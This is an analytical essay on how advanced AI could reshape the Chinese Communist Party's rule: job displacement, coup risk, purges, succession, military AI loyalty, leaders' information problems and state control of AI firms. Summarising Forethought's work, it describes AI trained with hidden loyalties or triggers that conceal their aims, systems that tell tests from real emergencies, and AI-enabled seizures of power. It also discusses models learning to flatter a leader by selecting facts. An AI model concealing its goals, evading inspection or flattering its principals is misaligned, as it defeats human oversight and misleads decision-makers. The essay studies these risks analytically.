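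The government has begun to prepare for AI's effect on jobs. In January 2026 the labour ministry promised a policy on the issue, according to Xinhua's *China to unveil policy to address AI's impact on jobs* (2026), and in October the State Council's General Office issued guidelines with 18 tasks. Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* lists job creation, training and early warning of job losses among their aims. Rai reports that the guidelines encourage companies that adopt AI on a large scale to set an "unemployment buffer period" for warning workers in advance and helping them retrain or move. The guidelines also call for risk assessments of some AI projects that could significantly affect jobs, and for caution in labour-intensive industries.

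Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University quoted by China Daily, called the guidelines an important shift. She said officials had previously let technology advance and left the labour market to adjust, but would now plan for both together. The guidelines mostly encourage companies rather than require them to act, though, and a company whose competitors have replaced their clerks with AI will find it hard to hold off doing the same. The guidelines also work against the government's push to spread AI. By the end of 2025, more than 30% of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI.

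The Party has survived mass layoffs before. State-owned companies shed more than 25 million workers between 1998 and the early 2000s. Many of them protested, mostly against their own employers and local officials, and the protests did not become a national movement. At the time, however, private companies were growing fast enough to hire many of those workers. AI that could do nearly all cognitive work would leave far fewer growing industries for people to move into. China's shrinking workforce would reduce the number of people displaced, since some of the jobs AI took over would otherwise have stayed empty.

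The Party would probably be most vulnerable partway through the transition, when AI might have taken many jobs but the police would still be human, with their children and siblings among the unemployed. A leadership worried about this could slow the use of AI in offices and speed it up in policing, so that it could control unrest before job losses caused it.

### Buying support

If AI made China much richer, the Party could also pay people who had lost their jobs. In 2024, China's output was about 135 trillion yuan and its average disposable income was about 41,000 yuan per person. If AI doubled output and the state took 30% of the increase, the state could give every citizen almost 29,000 yuan a year. Payments on that scale would replace much of the income people had lost and make it easier for the Party to claim that AI served everyone.

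Xi has been wary of such payments. In a 2021 speech on "common prosperity" he warned against welfare that supports lazy people. The October guidelines call for changes in how the economy distributes income, but put far more emphasis on keeping people in work. Unlike a monthly payment, a job also gives people something to do and a place where managers and Party members can watch them.

It is harder to say whether payments would make people more obedient. Citizens who lived on state transfers would have no employer to strike against, and an official could cut off their income. Xu's theory does not settle the question, because he limits it to dictatorships that do not live on resource income, and a China rich from AI might no longer fit that description. However, people would share a grievance if Beijing reduced a national payment. Workers who lost their jobs in the 1990s could blame a particular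 factory or mayor, whereas this cut would take money from hundreds of millions of people on the same day, and they would know Beijing was responsible.

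## The army, the leadership and the risk of a coup

Chinese police use AI to contain public unrest, but uprisings bring down few dictators. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik studied authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 other than by natural death or a constitutional process such as a vote. In the 303 cases where he could establish what happened, regime insiders removed 205 leaders (about 68%), uprisings 32, assassins 20 and foreign powers 16. Another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise.

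Svolik counts any forced removal by an insider as a coup, whether or not soldiers took part, so his figure includes Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Because the figure leaves out dictators who died in office or retired, it describes how dictators are forced out but not how likely they are to fall.

Svolik traces the removals to the way dictators share power. No court can make a dictator keep his promises to his allies, so only their ability to replace him restrains him. Svolik calls a regime where allies can still replace the leader a contested autocracy. In an established autocracy, the leader has become too strong for his allies to threaten, and his rule usually ends some other way, as when a stroke killed Stalin or a foreign invasion toppled Saddam Hussein.

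In Svolik's account, Chinese leaders from the 1980s onward reduced the risk of a coup by meeting regularly under fixed rules, which let them see whether the top leader was taking more power than they had agreed. Military AI could make this much harder to see. If the leader arrested a general, his colleagues would know, but if he changed whose orders a military AI system accepted, they might not find out until they tried to use it.

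### The guardianship dilemma

An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma, and it suggests that rulers must choose between a capable army and a safe one. McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that this logic is flawed, because generals who plan a coup must defeat the government and then the country's foreign enemies.

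Suppose a general values his present position at 4 and ruling the country at 10. A coup would succeed 60% of the time and otherwise leave him with nothing. With no enemy abroad, the coup is worth 6 to him on average, so he has reason to try it. Now suppose an enemy is about to attack. It would win 10% of the time against a united army and 50% of the time against an army weakened by a coup, and if it wins, the general loses everything. Loyalty is now worth 3.6 to him and the coup only 3, so he stays loyal.

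The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a strong foreign threat can make an army safer for its ruler. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that rulers can also manage the risk of a coup through budgets and their choice of generals. The remaining difficulty is that generals know more about the enemy than the ruler does.

If a foreign threat helps keep generals loyal, superintelligence could affect the loyalty of Chinese generals in opposite ways, depending on which country built it. An American lead would increase the foreign threat and make a coup more dangerous for the plotters. A Chinese lead that ended the threat would remove one of the generals' reasons to stay loyal, just as they gained control of far more powerful weapons.

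An army can also betray a ruler by failing to defend him. Jack Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime, and so have little motive to save the ruler from an uprising. In Romania in December 1989, the army stopped firing on demonstrators and Nicolae Ceaușescu was dead within days. The officers and engineers who ran an AI system would still have careers to protect under the next government, even though the system itself would not.

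Rulers often protect themselves by keeping armed forces that the army does not command. Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D’état* describes research by Erica De Bruin, who found that coups succeed less often against rulers with presidential guards or militarised police of this kind. China moved away from this arrangement in 2018, when the Central Military Commission took over the government's share of control of the People's Armed Police.

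### How many people a ruler needs

The winning coalition is the group whose support a ruler needs to stay in power. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors developed the idea in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), which compares the size of this group with that of the pool from which a ruler could choose its members. When the group is small and the pool is large, its members are easy to replace and have more reason to be loyal.

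Suppose a ruler needs 1,000 supporters from a pool of 100,000 candidates. If a challenger took over and chose his own 1,000 at random, each current supporter would have a 1% chance of being chosen. If AI did enough of the work of governing that a ruler needed only 100 supporters, that chance would fall to 0.1%. A supporter who cared only about his privileges would then help the challenger only if promised more than 1,000 times what he already had, up from 100 times.

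A smaller coalition also makes a plot easier to hide. If a challenger must recruit half the members, and each person he approaches has a 1% chance of informing on him, he is less likely to be exposed in a smaller coalition because he has to approach fewer people.

| Size of coalition | Chance of a place under a challenger | Recruits the plot needs | Chance that nobody informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 500 | 0.7% |
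| 100 | 0.1% | 50 | 61% |

If a ruler used AI to reduce his coalition to 100 people, his supporters would therefore have more to lose, but they could keep a plot secret more easily. The assumption of random choice also makes the ruler look safer than he would be, because a general whose troops the challenger needed could demand a place in the new coalition in advance. Nobody could make the challenger honour that bargain, however. The real numbers for China are unknown. The Party has more than 100 million members, but only a small fraction could plausibly hold a senior post.

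If AI did everything that the ruler's coalition of supporters now does, he would no longer need them, and they could threaten him only if they still controlled some of the AI systems.

### Three ways AI could help someone take power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how one person or a small group could use AI to seize a state with little human help. The argument is about AI that doesn't exist yet, systems that outperform the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

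One danger is AI that is openly loyal to a single leader. Soldiers sometimes refuse illegal or immoral orders, and a leader who expects them to refuse may not give such orders. Robots and drones that always obeyed him would remove that restraint. Forethought gives the example of a government that hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which comes first.

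AI could also have hidden loyalties. A company's chief executive might secretly train a system to serve him while it appeared to serve its users. If that system helped build the next generation, it could pass the loyalty on, eventually to systems the army uses. Researchers have already trained models to conceal their aims until a trigger appears, but Forethought considers today's versions basic and easy to discover. More capable systems might hide their purpose much better, especially if inspectors had only weaker AI to help them.

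A small group could gain exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's. The group could use it to plan a takeover, design weapons in secret or hack other people's military systems. Security rules would make this more likely, because governments and companies would share the most dangerous models with the fewest people.

None of these routes requires control of the whole army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene. In October 1976, less than a month after Mao died, his successor Hua Guofeng and the veteran marshal Ye Jianying used the leadership's guard unit to arrest Mao's widow and three of her allies. A Chinese leader's survival may depend more on who controls the guards around the leadership compound in Beijing than on who controls the fighter aircraft.

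### How these dangers apply to China

Forethought thinks AI-enabled coups could happen in both democracies and autocracies, although it designed its countermeasures for democracies. In a democracy, an army that obeyed the president above the law could keep him in office illegally. Xi already commands the Chinese army as chairman of the Central Military Commission. Under what the Party calls the chairman responsibility system, the chairman makes the final decision on all important military matters.

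AI loyal to Xi would change his relations with his colleagues more than his formal powers. His colleagues can still, in principle, remove him if they persuade officers to stand aside. They would lose that option if his guards were machines that obeyed only him, and China would become what Svolik calls an established autocracy, if it was not one already. Colleagues who expected this would have reason to act before the machines were in place, much as a declining state may attack before its rival grows too strong.

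Hidden loyalties in military AI are the greater danger for Xi himself. Private companies build many of China's best models, and army institutes and contractors would adapt them for military use. Anyone along that chain might insert an instruction to obey someone other than Xi. Inspectors can test a model in a way they can't test a general, by running thousands of copies through invented crises and comparing the results. These tests would be less useful if the model could tell them from a real emergency.

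Exclusive access seems less likely in China at present. Several companies have models of similar quality, and many are free to download, so no single group has much better AI than everybody else. A secret state project with most of the country's best chips might protect the technology from foreign spies, but it would give its managers capabilities that nobody else in the leadership could match or easily check.

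Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no one person should direct enough of it to stage a coup. China could adopt the first measure without much political difficulty, but the second conflicts with the chairman's authority over the whole army.

### The purges

The removals of senior officers since 2023 are the best available evidence of how much Xi trusts the army's current commanders. In June 2024 the Party expelled Li Shangfu, a former defence minister. In October 2025 it expelled He Weidong, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Miao Hua, who ran the army's political work. In January 2026, according to The Rio Times, investigations began into the commission's senior vice chairman, Zhang Youxia, and the chief of the joint staff, Liu Zhenli.

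The national legislature removed Zhang and Liu from the state's version of the commission on 28 August, as AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported. The Politburo expelled them from the Party on 21 September. According to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), investigators found that they had formed "self-serving cliques", been disloyal to the Party and taken huge bribes in return for promotions. The Party referred their suspected crimes to military prosecutors.

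Of the six officers who joined Xi on the Central Military Commission in 2022, only Zhang Shengmin remains. He previously ran the army's anti-corruption investigations. On 29 October he became the first person to join the Politburo outside a Party congress since 1994, Neil Thomas of the Asia Society told Mint. The Party did not fill the commission's five empty seats.

The purges reach far below the commission. Singh's *How Xi Jinping’s sweeping military purge echoed* quotes Suyash Desai, an analyst of the Chinese army, who estimates that more than 55% of its top leadership has gone. The Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles, lost its commander in 2023. His replacement came from the navy, apparently to break up existing networks, and the Party expelled him too in October 2025. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* reported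 in August 2026 that acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many senior posts.

Corruption may explain many of these cases, since missile forces and equipment departments handle large contracts, but political motives are also possible. An officer who sells promotions gains subordinates who owe their careers to him, and Xi might see that network as a danger even if its members only wanted money. Associated Press' *China's military promotes 2 new generals after anti-corruption purge thins ranks* (2026) describes the shake-up as an apparent effort to secure the army's loyalty to the Party and to Xi.

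It is hard to tell whether the purges show strength or fear. Xi removed five of the Central Military Commission's six other members without any visible resistance, which suggests that they could no longer threaten him. *Pembersihan Militer Tiongkok, Jenderal Senior Sekutu Dekat Xi Jinping Ikut Dicopot* (Okezone, 2026) cites analysts who think the purge has tightened his control and made the army somewhat less ready to fight. But one of the five, Zhang Youxia, was the son of a close comrade of Xi's father, and observers had considered him Xi's most influential military ally. If Xi believes the charges against Zhang, he could not rely on family ties and decades of acquaintance to judge whom to trust.

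In Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), the Central Committee credited Xi's campaign with removing "serious dangers" hidden within the Party, the state and the military. But two weeks before that meeting, the Party's theory journal published a speech in which Xi complained that officials ignored some directives or carried them out wrongly, according to ABC Color's *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026).

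In early December the commission issued new rules that call for choosing officers who are loyal to the Party and are what they appear to be, according to UDN's *共軍反腐持續…軍委5人落馬剩習近平、張升民 選人用人要求對黨忠誠*. RTP's *China revê critérios de promoção militar para reforçar lealdade política* reports that around the same time the army's newspaper acknowledged that loyalty remains hard to judge in "two-faced" officers. The newspaper blamed vague criteria, infrequent checks and limited tools for assessing people, and wanted the army to watch officers on and off duty, in public and in private.

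AI could help with that kind of monitoring well before it replaced any officers. More capable systems would also appeal to a leader who distrusts his generals, because AI cannot sell promotions. But RTP lists the departments that develop military equipment among those the purges hit hardest. Departments like these would presumably help buy and test the AI, so Xi would have to trust their work at least as much as he once trusted Zhang Youxia.

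### Succession and the 2027 congress

Xi is 73 and has no visible successor. The 2027 congress will probably give him a fourth five-year term as general secretary. Fakti's *Xi Jinping knows what kind of successor he is looking for* retells a *Foreign Policy* essay by the Chinese writer Deng Yuwen, who thinks no recognised heir is likely to emerge before then. Deng instead sees officials born in the 1970s taking over as governors and ministers. When one of them, Zhu Junmin, became acting mayor of Shanghai in September, some observers regarded him as a possible heir, but Deng doubts that it is so simple.

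Future general secretaries used to appear in the top Party posts about five years before taking over, according to the Czech China specialist Martin Hála, whose views SITA's *Čo bude, keď sa Si Ťin-pching pominie?* (2026) reports. Xi, for example, joined the Standing Committee in 2007 and became general secretary in 2012. Hála complains that Xi dismantled the rules for handing over power and put nothing in their place. If Xi left suddenly, nobody could say with confidence what would happen.

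A leader has reason to avoid naming an heir, because officials start to court the heir, and he gains his own following and an interest in the leader's early departure. Mao had Lin Biao written into the Party's constitution as his successor in 1969. Two years later Lin died in a plane crash while fleeing the country, and the Party accused him of plotting a coup.

A leader guarded by machines that obey him could name an heir with less fear, because the heir would have no troops to use against him. He might also feel less need to name one, since AI could do much of the work an ageing leader would otherwise give to a deputy. In either case, his death would be more dangerous if nobody had settled who would control the machines next.

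### Loyalty to Xi, to his office or to the Party

Suppose AI eventually runs most of China's drones, missiles and military communications, and reliably follows the orders of whoever its builders gave the highest authority. That could be Xi himself, whoever is general secretary, or the Party's collective bodies, such as the Politburo. Xi's death would test each arrangement, as would a Politburo split over whether to remove him.

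If the systems obeyed Xi personally, his death would leave them without a commander. They might be designed to stop when he died, which could leave China almost defenceless until engineers changed them. Or they might follow instructions he had left on who should rule next, with no room for anyone to bargain. His staff would also be tempted to hide his death and keep issuing orders in his name. By the traditional account, this happened when China's First Emperor died on a journey in 210 BC. His chancellor and a palace eunuch concealed the death, forged an order for his eldest son to kill himself, and put a younger son on the throne.

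While Xi was alive, a split in the Politburo would barely affect his control of the army. A majority could vote to remove him, but the AI systems would still carry out his orders. Khrushchev gave way in 1964 partly because the head of the security police had joined the plot against him. Xi's opponents would have no such person to recruit, except perhaps the engineers who maintained the systems.

If AI systems were built to obey an office rather than Xi personally, his death would be less disruptive, provided that everyone agreed who held the office. Under the Party's constitution, the Central Committee elects the general secretary, but no one succeeds automatically, so the systems would need an interim commander. Their builders would also have to decide which office the systems should obey. Jiang Zemin remained chairman of the Central Military Commission for almost two years after Hu Jintao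 became general secretary in 2002. During that time, systems that obeyed the general secretary would have taken orders from Hu while Jiang formally commanded the army.

In a split, the general secretary would keep the army until his opponents formally replaced him, so both sides would fight over the meeting that could do so. A similar fight took place in Moscow in 1957, when most of the Soviet Party's top body wanted to dismiss Khrushchev and he insisted that only the larger Central Committee could. The defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, provided military aircraft to bring the committee's members to Moscow, and they backed Khrushchev. Four months later Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov, who had become too powerful. Khrushchev could have ordered the aircraft himself if the army had obeyed his office.

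This arrangement would also help every later general secretary. Deng's successors had to win over the officer corps after taking office, which gave their colleagues time to judge them. A new leader with an obedient AI army would have full control on his first day, even if the Party had chosen him as a weak compromise.

AI systems loyal to the Party's collective bodies would handle the leader's death best, because the Politburo would go on giving orders while the Central Committee chose a successor. But a Politburo of 24 members could split 12 to 12, leaving the systems with no valid order to follow. Either side could break the tie by detaining one opponent, so the builders would have to decide in advance whether a detained member still had a vote. The Central Military Commission avoids ties by giving its chairman the final decision, but if the Politburo gave its leader the same power, control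 would no longer be collective.

Collective control would also be too slow for war. The Politburo couldn't meet in the few minutes before a missile landed, so its members would have to let one person act for them in an emergency. That person would almost certainly be the chairman of the commission, who could then declare an emergency during a political crisis. The members would need a way to take this authority back without his consent.

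Xi would presumably prefer systems that obeyed him personally, while his colleagues would be safer with collective control. In its official language, the Party avoids this choice by demanding that officers be loyal to the Party and treating that as the same thing as loyalty to Xi. Human officers can accept both loyalties because they have to choose only if the two conflict. Engineers who trained a military system on the same slogans without ranking the two loyalties would repeat the mistake in Forethought's example of the robot soldiers. If they did rank them, Politburo members would want to know whether the Party or Xi came first.

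## What the leader knows and whose advice he follows

A leader whose army obeyed him completely could still give it disastrous orders if nobody told him the truth. Repression makes people hide what they think, so a repressive ruler learns less about his own failures and threats to his power. Political scientists call this the dictator's information problem, or the dictator's dilemma, as Ronald Wintrobe named it in 1998. Rulers need to know what their colleagues intend as well as what the public wants, as Talgatova (2026) points out in *Information Control in Autocracies*, and fear distorts what they hear about both.

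*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) begins with Ceaușescu, who stepped onto a balcony in Bucharest in December 1989 expecting applause and was shocked when the crowd jeered. In its model, a popular ruler is always cheered, and an unpopular one is cheered more often the more repressive he is. Suppose a ruler thinks there is a 40% chance that he is popular. If only 20% of unpopular rulers would be cheered, hearing cheers raises his estimate to 77%. If repression is harsh enough that 90% would be, his estimate rises only to 43%, so he learns almost nothing from the cheering.

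He must then either pay to mobilise his security forces against a threat that may not exist, or gamble that the cheers are sincere. But Gehlbach and colleagues find that ignorance doesn't always make a ruler less safe. A very repressive regime can mobilise cheaply, so it does whenever it is in doubt. Rulers are most likely to be caught unprepared when repression is moderate. If China is among the very repressive regimes, its leaders' ignorance may lead to bad policy more often than it threatens their power.

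### How bad news gets lost in China

During the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign for rapid industrialisation, which began in 1958, provincial officials competed to report ever larger harvests, according to *How the Coronavirus Revealed Authoritarianism’s Fatal Flaw*. Based on these figures, China agreed to export food, and famine followed within months.

State journalists and researchers write secret reports for officials, called *neican* ("internal reference"), on strikes, corruption and accidents that newspapers cannot cover. The Associated Press reporter Dake Kang interviewed a dozen Chinese academics, businesspeople and state journalists for *In Xi’s China, even internal reports fall prey to censorship* (2022). They said Xi's crackdowns had made the reports more cautious. Reporters could also be bribed. Officials in Shanxi once gave reporters cash and gold ingots to cover up a mine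 accident that had killed 38 people.

The early coronavirus outbreak in Wuhan shows how censorship can undermine even confidential reporting to the leadership. A Xinhua reporter told the public that the disease did not spread between people, while privately warning Beijing that it was dangerous. She also publicised the arrest of eight "rumormongers", who were in fact doctors warning each other, and her story discouraged others from speaking up. Dali Yang, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, told Kang that her internal reports lulled officials into thinking the outbreak was under control.

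Officials also have reasons to falsify ordinary statistics. *Juking the Stats?* (Wallace, 2014) compared provincial figures for economic growth, which make headlines and affect careers, with figures for electricity, which get less attention. The gap between them widened in years when provincial leaders changed. Xi knows that officials do this. In a speech to provincial leaders in January 2026, he listed falsification among officials' faults (Zhejiang Daily, 2026). A month later, the Party began a five-month campaign to teach officials a "correct" idea of achievement, according to the South China Morning Post. Beijing will rely partly on reports from the same officials to judge how well the campaign worked.

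### An adviser that reads everything

AI could seem like an ideal replacement for the frightened official. It could read every petition, court filing, invoice and hospital record in the country, and it has no career to protect and gains nothing from bribes. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) quotes the historian Yuval Harari, who argued in 2018 that the desire to concentrate all information in one place, the great handicap of 20th-century dictatorships, might become their decisive advantage. *Who needs democracy when you have data?* (Larson, 2018) compares China's data gathering to Multivac, a computer in an Isaac Asimov story that calculates an election result by questioning one citizen, so that nobody has to vote.

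The most ambitious hope is that AI could make central planning work. In 1920 the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that if the state owned all the factories and machines, nobody would trade them, so they would have no real prices and planners could not compare different ways of producing something. Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could set prices by trial and error, raising them when goods ran short and lowering them when goods piled up. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) notes that the debate already had the structure of an algorithm. Friedrich Hayek changed the question in 1945 by arguing, as *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) explains, that the knowledge a planner needs is scattered among millions of people, much of it specific to a place and moment, and never reaches any single mind.

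Cheap computing and plentiful data have reopened this argument, which economists call the socialist calculation debate. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, predicted in 2016 that planning would play a growing part in the economy over the next 30 years. A superintelligence could run Lange's procedure for every product in every town, and sensors now collect much of what Hayek thought only the person on the spot could know. For example, a vibration sensor can now detect that a machine is about to fail, which in 1945 perhaps only a foreman could tell.

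Hayek's argument holds up better for facts that don't exist until people make a choice, such as what a family would give up for a larger flat, or whether an invention would sell. And if a factory's target rises whenever it produces more, its manager has a reason to hide spare capacity, whether a person or an AI reads his reports. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (2026) claims to prove that no algorithm on a physical device can solve the planner's problem. But the proof concerns a method that would give the right answer for any economy, whereas a Chinese planner would need only a good enough answer for China's. Beijing could also keep markets and their prices, and use AI to direct credit and subsidies. This would avoid much of Mises's objection while giving the Party more control over private companies.

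### The reply in "Spirals of Delusion"

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, expect AI to make a dictator's information worse. Machine learning systems improve by comparing their guesses with what happens, so they need accurate feedback. In democracies, elections, journalists and protesters supply some of it, but autocracies suppress much of this feedback. The leader's beliefs then shape what the system measures, and its results repeat those beliefs to him as if they were objective findings.

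If two towns are equally discontented but police happen to have arrested six people in one and four in the other, software that assigns patrols in proportion to past arrests will send 60% of patrols to the first town. If every patrol makes about the same number of arrests, 60% of next year's arrests will happen there too. The forecast will seem right every year, even though the towns are equally discontented.

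Something similar can happen without AI. Xi promoted his campaign against rural poverty as a triumph of big data, but some officials met its targets by moving villagers into city apartments, where some fell back into poverty. Xi later questioned whether uniform numerical targets were the right approach. Farrell has since described the article's bolder arguments as "plausibility claims". The article appeared just before ChatGPT, and most of its examples concern software trained on arrests, clicks or job applications rather than models trained on much of the world's writing.

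### Tests on censored data

Eddie Yang, a political scientist now at Purdue University, has tested part of the argument. He took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company had built to detect politically sensitive content. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, to the training data improved the model significantly, while adding more censored posts barely helped. Yang reports in a summary reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) that the AI became less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression, and that it lost even more accuracy in a crisis, when people began to say what they really thought.

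Farrell concludes that authoritarian governments depend on freer countries for accurate information. One of his readers compared this to an old joke that the Soviets, even after conquering the world, would have to keep Finland capitalist to know what prices to set.

Yang measured how well software spots sensitive posts, so his result is only indirect evidence about the advice a leader would get. Chinese models also learn from foreign text and from the answers of American models, so they depend less on what people dare to write in China. Censored sources still affect what software learns. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared software trained on Baidu Baike, a Chinese encyclopedia, with software trained on the Chinese Wikipedia, which Beijing often blocks. The two programs associated very different adjectives with democracy, freedom and collective action.

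A more recent test suggests that deliberate intervention may matter more than the training data. *Inside the Black Box* (2026) describes a study in which a researcher named Pan and a colleague found that Chinese language models censored more of their answers even in English, where their sources should have been more varied. One answer wrongly credited a person with contributions to nuclear weapons technology, and the researchers could not tell whether the model had been instructed to mislead or lacked accurate data. If companies add most of the censorship on purpose, to comply with rules on what chatbots may tell the public, they could also build a version without it for the leadership. This would be the AI equivalent of *neican*, and its developers would face some of the same pressures as *neican* reporters.

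### What a superintelligence could find out

Yang argues in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that better algorithms, more computing power and more data cannot solve the problem. He is probably right about any system that relies only on people's public statements. If contented and frightened citizens write the same posts, even a superintelligent system could not tell them apart by reading the posts.

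A superintelligence could look for evidence that is harder to fake than official reports. It could check a province's growth figures against freight, satellite images and power use, as Wallace did with electricity alone. It might have noticed unusual pneumonia admissions in Wuhan before local officials decided what to tell Beijing, but only if it had the hospital records. China had built an online system for reporting diseases after the SARS epidemic of 2003, but the Wuhan authorities did not use it as intended. Officials would also adapt to the new checks, so if Beijing compared growth with electricity use, some factories would run empty machines.

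Some of the information a ruler wants may not exist in advance. Whether a person will join a protest depends partly on how many others turn up, and Gehlbach and colleagues cite research on East Germany, where people learned how widespread discontent was only once crowds were on the streets. A superintelligence might estimate the odds of such a cascade very well and still fail to predict when it would come.

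Even with a good lie detector, a leader must choose how much evidence to demand before punishing someone. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) calls this the calibration dilemma, because a low threshold punishes innocent people while a high one misses real threats. If 1,000 of 100,000 official reports were false, an AI that caught 95% of the false ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the honest ones would accuse 950 liars and 4,950 honest officials. If Beijing punished them all, honest officials would have little reason to stay honest. A superintelligence would make fewer mistakes, but the leader would still face this choice unless it made almost none.

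### Whether it would flatter him

An AI adviser has no career of its own, but its advice could damage the careers of the people who build it. One Chinese expert successfully recommended in an internal report that China's foreign minister call his Ukrainian counterpart. When a colleague suggested also recommending that Xi call President Zelensky, the expert replied, "If I do that, I won't be able to write another report again," according to an academic who spoke to Kang. Xi and Zelensky spoke in April 2023, 14 months after Russia's invasion. An engineer whose system told Xi that one of his favourite policies had failed might fear for their career in the same way.

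Flattery can also come from training rather than fear. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it had made the model too flattering. If officials rated answers by how well they matched Xi's speeches, training would push a model much further toward flattery. A more capable model might flatter more skilfully, choosing true facts that led the leader to the conclusion he already preferred.

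A leader who wanted the truth could compare the advice he got with what later happened. This works for forecasts of exports or harvests, which he can check every year. It doesn't work for a revolution or an invasion of Taiwan, where he would have almost no earlier cases to check and a wrong forecast could end his rule. He could also put the same question to AI systems from several companies, but if every company was afraid of him, the systems' answers would tend to be wrong in the same direction.

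### Whether a leader who always follows advice still rules

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. A boss who knows much less than an adviser may approve whatever the adviser proposes, which gives the adviser real authority. Xi would be in this position if he had a trustworthy superintelligence advising him. If it were right in 95% of their disagreements, he would be wrong about 19 of every 20 times he overruled it, so a sensible leader would soon stop overruling it.

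The leader would still rule in an important sense if he chose the goals and the AI only found ways to reach them. But goals and means are hard to separate in politics. An AI asked how to take Taiwan with the fewest losses would produce a plan, but the same AI might advise against trying if asked whether taking Taiwan would make the Party safer. Whoever wrote the questions, chose the data or summarised the answers would therefore share the leader's power. The Central Committee's General Office does much of this work in the Party today, managing the paperwork that reaches the top leaders.

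Xi's colleagues would want access to the AI too. If every member of the Politburo could consult it, his opponents could quote any forecast that his plan would fail, and he would have trouble explaining why he knew better. That would give him good reason to restrict access. But if only Xi could consult it, his colleagues would have to take his word for what it had advised, and they would have good reason to suspect that he was using its authority to support his own decisions.

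### Misjudging a rival

Bad information is most dangerous when it concerns another country's strength. Fearon's 1995 article argues that rational governments can fight because nobody can enforce their promises, or because each has private information about its own strength and an incentive to misrepresent it.

In a simple example, a disputed territory is worth 100 to both China and its opponent, and each would lose 10 by going to war. If China has a 30% chance of winning, it can expect 20 from fighting, and its opponent 60, so both would be better off with any deal that gave China between 20 and 40. But if Xi's advisers convince him that the chance is 60%, he expects 50 from a war and refuses anything less. His opponent still offers at most 40, so they fight. In this example, a deal remains possible if Xi overestimates his chance by up to 20 percentage points, which matches the two sides'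 combined losses from war.

*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* argues that repression makes losing power more dangerous for a dictator, so he chooses advisers for loyalty over competence, and they are more likely to let him make mistakes like the invasion. Xi's purges could have this effect in the Chinese army. An AI that was both loyal and competent would remove the need to choose between the two, which is the best reason to think it might make China's foreign policy more cautious. For example, it could tell Xi that the landing ships were not ready when a new general was too nervous to say so.

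Accurate advice could favour war by showing that an attack would succeed. Advice that told Xi what he already believed could make him either overconfident or too fearful. If he believes that the West plots colour revolutions, an AI that learned to confirm that suspicion would exaggerate what the United States meant to do with its own superintelligence, and make a preventive attack look more necessary than it was.

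American officials could not see the advice Xi was receiving. Those who assumed that his AI was excellent might mistake a blunder in the Taiwan Strait for a calculated move, and conclude that China knew of a weakness in American forces that they had missed.

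## Whether the Party could control the companies and the system itself

Because private companies build many of China's best AI models, a Chinese superintelligence would probably come from one of them. Before Xi could trust it to command his army or advise him on a war, the Party would need to control both the people who built it and the system itself. The Party has long experience controlling companies, but nobody has yet had to control a machine more capable than its operators.

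### How the Party steers AI companies

Companies must pass a security assessment before they offer AI to the public. They must also register each chatbot or similar service with the Cyberspace Administration, which had registered 302 by the end of 2024. The agency also investigates companies already in business. In September 2026 it was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had sent their users' queries to Claude, an American model, according to InternetUA's summary of a Gizmodo report.

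The Party also has members inside the companies. Its constitution requires any workplace with three or more full members to form a Party organisation. In a state-owned company, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the managers make them. In a private company, the committee mainly promotes Party policy and checks that the business obeys the law. Some of its members may be engineers who know the company's models well, but the company decides their pay and promotion.

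State bodies sometimes buy small stakes, known as golden shares, that carry unusual rights. In 2021 a firm partly owned by the Cyberspace Administration's investment fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The director can see what the company is doing and object to what it publishes, but one vote in three is not enough to direct its research.

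Since early 2026, leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed approval to travel abroad. Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported in September that officials had begun to extend the rule to some executives' spouses and children. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) describes new exit bans for people who endanger "industrial or technological security". Beijing has long treated its nuclear scientists similarly. The restrictions keep knowledge in China, but Bloomberg points out that ambitious engineers may leave earlier in their careers, before officials consider them important.

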